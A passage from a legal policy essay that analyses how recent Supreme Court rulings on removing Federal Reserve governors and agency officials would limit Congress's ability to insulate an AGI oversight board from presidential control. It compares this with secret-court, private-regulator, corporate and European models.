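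Gorsuch's question matters for anyone drafting a law on AGI. When the Court has struck down a rule protecting officials from dismissal, it has usually left the agency's other powers in place. If it did the same with an AGI board, the board would keep its power over the project, and the president would control the board. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying that the project's authority to train new systems ends if a court strikes down the board members' protection from dismissal. Courts generally follow such clauses, and a president who wanted the project to continue would then have a reason not to challenge the board.

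### *Trump v. Cook*

Roberts also wrote the Cook opinion, released the same day. Brett Kavanaugh and the three justices who had dissented in *Slaughter* joined him, and the vote was 5 to 4. Formally, the Court only refused to suspend the order keeping Cook in office during her lawsuit, but it also settled several questions in its opinion.

The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" and doesn't define the term. The government argued that:

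- judges may not review the president's decision that there is cause,
- almost any concern about a governor's conduct or fitness is enough, and
- judges can't keep a dismissed governor in office while they consider the case.

Roberts rejected all three arguments because accepting any of them would in effect let a president dismiss governors at will. He also rejected Cook's view that only poor performance in office or having been ineligible for appointment could justify removal. A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main issue is whether the misconduct shows the governor is unfit, or whether the president simply wants someone "more congenial".

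The majority ruled on the narrower ground that Cook was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The government didn't have to give her a trial, and an exchange of letters might have been enough, but a social media post telling her to resign was not. The justices did not decide whether she had committed fraud, or whether the alleged fraud would be cause for removing her. They left Trump free to try again with a fair procedure.

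The government had not disputed that Congress may protect Fed governors, but Justice Clarence Thomas did, so the majority answered him with a historical argument. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second Bank in 1816, and kept both out of the president's control. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors, and private shareholders chose the rest. In Roberts's view, the Fed carries on the principle behind those banks, that monetary policy should be free of political interference.

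Thomas replied that the early banks were very different from the Fed. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort. The Fed's governors can fine people, ban them from banking and limit debit card fees, which looks like executive power under the rule in *Slaughter*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should not have raised the constitutional question. But she agreed that the differences were larger than the majority admitted, and asked how history could support both a categorical rule and an exception to it. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Gorsuch, objected that the Court had decided too much too early, before any court had examined the mortgage documents. Only Thomas argued that presidents must be able to dismiss governors at will.

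Thomas and Barrett have the stronger argument about powers. The early banks influenced the supply of credit, but they had nothing like the Fed's authority over other firms. The exception seems to rest at least as much on what would happen without it as on the Fed's resemblance to those banks. Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about the Fed's status could cause turmoil in the world economy. That is a good reason not to disturb an institution that markets already depend on, but it isn't a reason to protect a board that doesn't exist yet.

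### What has happened to Cook since

Cook said the case was about her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). The White House soon began a second attempt to remove her. In August she sent it a letter denying intentional wrongdoing (Volkova 2026, *Cook denies 'intentional wrongdoing' as Trump seeks ouster*).

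On October 9 Trump set up a committee to investigate Fed governor Lisa Cook and ordered her to answer its questions at the White House in early November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, who leads the federal agency on job discrimination; and Keith Sonderling, Trump's pick for labor secretary. Cook's lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision" and said she would not attend, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The committee had already warned that it might hold her absence against her. The hearing has been moved to December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*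 (2026).

In early December, more than 15 months after Trump announced that he had fired her, Cook was still a governor, mostly because a court order kept her in office during the lawsuit. An AGI board would need the same protection even more, because if a dismissed member had to wait 15 months to return, the project could have trained and started using several new systems by then. A later victory in court would not change those systems.

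### An AGI board has no First Bank behind it

A commission that licensed or fined AI companies, like the one Cass Sunstein proposed, would regulate them roughly as the FTC regulates other businesses, so after *Slaughter* a president could almost certainly dismiss its members at will. The same is probably true of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the model for Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI board. Trump had already dismissed one nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

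A board overseeing a government project would restrain the government rather than private companies. A defender could point to that difference, but it probably weakens the board's position, because the project would belong to national defense, where the president is also commander in chief. Congress set up the War Department in 1789, and its head served at the president's pleasure. The closest example of a protected body with similar work is the Atomic Energy Commission, but it dates from 1946, and the majority in *Slaughter* gave little weight to practices that began in the twentieth century.

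Congress couldn't easily solve the problem by giving the AGI body's job to the Fed. Roberts wrote in a footnote in *Cook* that the Supreme Court was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

Even full protection from dismissal would do little to insulate a new board from the president in office when it began work. Long terms limit a president's appointments to the Fed only because earlier presidents have filled the other seats, but on a new board every seat is empty. When Congress restructured the Fed in 1935, Roosevelt chose all the members of the new Board. If AGI is only a few years away, the Senate's power to reject nominees may matter more than any rule about dismissal.

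### Who may see the secrets?

A president can also get rid of an overseer by taking away access to secrets. Thomas Egan, a laborer at a US Navy base for nuclear submarines, lost his job in 1983 after the Navy denied him a security clearance. He appealed to a board that protects federal employees from unfair dismissal, but in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 that the board could not review the reasons for the denial. The majority wrote that the president's authority over national security information comes from the Constitution and exists even if Congress has passed no law granting it.

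Under *Egan*, a president might leave a troublesome board member in office but cut off their access to safety reports. The member could still vote but would have nothing to base the vote on. This would help the project if it can go ahead unless the board objects. If the project needs the board's approval, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends, members who haven't seen the evidence can refuse to give it.

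*Egan* leaves Congress some role. The majority said that courts are reluctant to interfere in national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress regulated secrets about atomic weapons in 1946, and it could pass a law entitling board members to see the project's records for as long as they hold office. Nobody knows whether the present Court would uphold such a law if a president objected.

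Oversight of secret work can be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump disabled the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines classified surveillance programs, without abolishing it. He dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving only one member, too few for the board to open new investigations. The law that created the board after the September 11 attacks did not expressly protect its members from dismissal, so this wasn't a failure of legal protection.

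### What Congress could still protect

The two rulings leave more room to insulate bodies that don't make executive decisions. No court has considered an AGI board, so the last column below is a prediction.

| What the body does | Existing example | Could the president dismiss its members at will? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes and enforces rules for AI companies | FTC | Yes |
| Approves or blocks steps in a government AGI project | No close example | Very probably |
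| Investigates and reports to Congress | Government Accountability Office | Probably not |
| Reviews requests as a court | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | No |

In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court distinguished the power to enforce the law from the power to investigate and inform, which can be part of Congress's own work. Only Congress can remove the head of the Government Accountability Office, who serves a 15-year term. An AGI auditor on the same terms could warn Congress about a dangerous system but couldn't stop the project. The auditor would also depend on the executive branch for access to secrets, so *Egan* would still be a problem.

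Federal judges have life tenure and can block government actions. Eleven of them sit on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and approves or rejects government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents. Congress could try to require a similar court's approval before an AGI project's main training run. But judges decide whether a request meets a legal standard, so Congress would have to define "safe enough", a difficulty that any AGI mandate faces. The Constitution also limits the tasks Congress may give judges. Surveillance orders resemble the search warrants that judges have issued for centuries, but courts have never made decisions like whether to train an AI system.

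### A private regulator like FINRA

The Treasury's 2026 proposal for an industry body like FINRA would avoid the issue of dismissing government officials, because FINRA is a private organization. Nearly all American firms that sell securities to the public have to join FINRA, which writes rules for them, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees fund it, so, like the Fed, it doesn't need an annual budget from Congress. It can also pay more than the government, which would help a regulator compete with AI companies for staff.

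But the law allows private regulators only if a government agency supervises them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. After *Slaughter*, a president can presumably dismiss the SEC's commissioners at will. A private AI regulator supervised this way would therefore be one step removed from the president but not independent. If Congress weakened the government's supervision to make the regulator more independent, a court would be more likely to strike down the arrangement.

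The regional Federal Reserve banks are privately owned but help set interest rates. In *Cook*, Roberts treated this mixture of public and private control as part of what makes the Fed unique, so Congress can't count on the Court allowing it elsewhere.

A private regulator would also be a poor fit for a secret government project. FINRA's member firms compete and serve the public, so customers and rivals can report misconduct. A government project might have no customers or rivals who could complain, and the regulator's staff would need security clearances from the government they were overseeing.

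### Protection inside AI companies

If companies build AGI, their own rules can protect the people who say no. The Constitution's limits on protecting officials don't apply to company directors, because they don't exercise the president's power.

Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, has a version of for-cause removal. Shareholders can normally remove a director without giving a reason. But if a company staggers its directors' terms, so that only some come up for election each year, shareholders need cause to remove one early unless the company's charter says otherwise. A company could reserve some of these seats for people responsible for safety and require their consent before it trained or released a new model.

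Anthropic has gone further by giving a trust the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company. But when Anthropic described the arrangement in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement.

Legal power may also have little effect in a crisis. OpenAI's board had clear authority to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had fired him lost their seats. The Fed's governors are in a stronger position, because their staff can't take the central bank's powers to another employer.

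Legislators could strengthen such protection by making it mandatory. EU privacy law already obliges many organizations to appoint a data protection officer and forbids them to dismiss or penalize the officer for doing the job. A law could protect a chief safety officer at each leading AI company in the same way. It would protect the officer from the company's managers, but it wouldn't help if the government took over the company, as Aschenbrenner expects.

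### Britain and the European Union

Parliament could protect a British AGI board by ordinary law, since no court can strike down an act of Parliament for limiting ministers' power to dismiss officials. Parliament has already done this for the Bank of England, which can remove its governor early only with the Chancellor's consent and only for reasons such as bankruptcy, long absence or being unfit for the job.

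The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 offers a closer model, because it covers secret work. A minister who wants to intercept someone's calls needs approval from a judicial commissioner, who must be a current or former senior judge. Commissioners serve for three years, and the prime minister can remove one only if both houses of Parliament vote for it, except in a few cases such as a prison sentence. In an emergency a minister can act first, but a commissioner must review the decision within three working days.

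The commissioners are the best existing example of insulated officials with a veto over secret government decisions. But they review many similar requests, so they can build up experience, and they can stop an interception that turns out to be unjustified. A review three days after the government had started using a dangerous AGI might come too late, so an AGI version of the act would need to omit the emergency exception or make it very narrow. A British government with a secure majority could also change the law fairly quickly.

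EU treaties protect central bankers more strongly. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the ECB's executive board early, and only at the ECB's request. Governors of the national central banks can also appeal to that court if their governments dismiss them. In 2018 Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. The Court of Justice overturned the ban the next year because Latvia had not provided enough evidence of serious misconduct. A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023. Such strong protection makes it hard to remove an honest official on a false charge, but it can also make it hard to remove a guilty one.

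To be as well protected as the ECB, an AGI body would need a treaty ratified by all 27 EU member states. The current treaties leave national security to the member states, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems built only for military or national security use. European law could therefore insulate a public, civilian AGI body quite well, but a secret military one would fall mostly under national law. A treaty that included the United States would be less secure, because presidents have often withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress.

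### Does the Fed's independence come from Congress?

The political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel would put less weight on court rulings. (She is not the Binder who studied partisan trust in the Fed.) Their 2017 book *The Myth of Independence* argues that the Fed and Congress depend on each other. Congress needs the Fed to run monetary policy and take the blame when the economy does badly, and the Fed needs support in Congress to make unpopular decisions and keep its powers. Binder and Spindel found that legislators introduce more bills about the Fed when unemployment is high. After a crisis, Congress tends to attack the Fed, then give it more power and require it to explain itself more, as it did in 1935 and 2010.

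Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. After Powell disclosed the subpoenas, Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, promised to oppose any Fed nominee until the matter was resolved. Republicans had a majority of only two on the committee, so one defection could produce a tie. In *Cook*, Roberts wrote that any change to the Fed's protection must come from Congress. But Congress as a whole did little to defend Cook. She kept her job because of the courts, so legal protection doesn't just reflect political support.

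An AGI board would find it harder to earn that support. Legislators hear about interest rates from voters with mortgages and from businesses in their districts, and they can blame the Fed because its decisions are public. If a board's decisions were secret, few voters would notice that it had prevented something dangerous, and few legislators would gain by defending it. But AI companies and defense officials would know exactly what the board had stopped them from doing.

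### The case for leaving the president in charge

Many people would say that the president should control an AGI project because voters choose the president. Roberts writes in *Slaughter* that people then know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that officials who don't answer to the president are still subject to politics, and often end up answering to members of Congress instead. Binder and Spindel describe much the same dependence on Congress, but they don't treat it as a reason for presidential control.

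A serious objection to an AGI board is that voters couldn't remove its members, even if they were wrong, too close to the companies, or so cautious that a dictatorship built AGI first. Americans have sided with a president against an independent bank before. Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832 and easily won reelection that year. Roberts blames the bank's end for much of the financial instability that followed, but the voters were entitled to make that choice.

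Elections are a weaker check on a secret AGI project, however. Voters can't blame a president for a decision they don't know about. A president in a second term can't run again, and a project might start and finish between two elections. The argument for presidential control assumes that voters can correct a mistake at the next election, but that election might not be fair if AGI let a president rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, as Bostrom fears.

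Congress can share control without creating an independent board. It could forbid the project to begin its main training run, or to start using the finished system, until a new law allowed it. The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling against the legislative veto stops Congress from reserving a decision for itself alone, but it allows a ban that lasts until both houses and the president agree to lift it. Congress could also refuse to pay for the work. Congress and the president would then both have to approve each step, and the president could not fire members of Congress who refused. Congress would have to vote on a few very technical questions, perhaps at short notice, and its members would need to see the evidence first.
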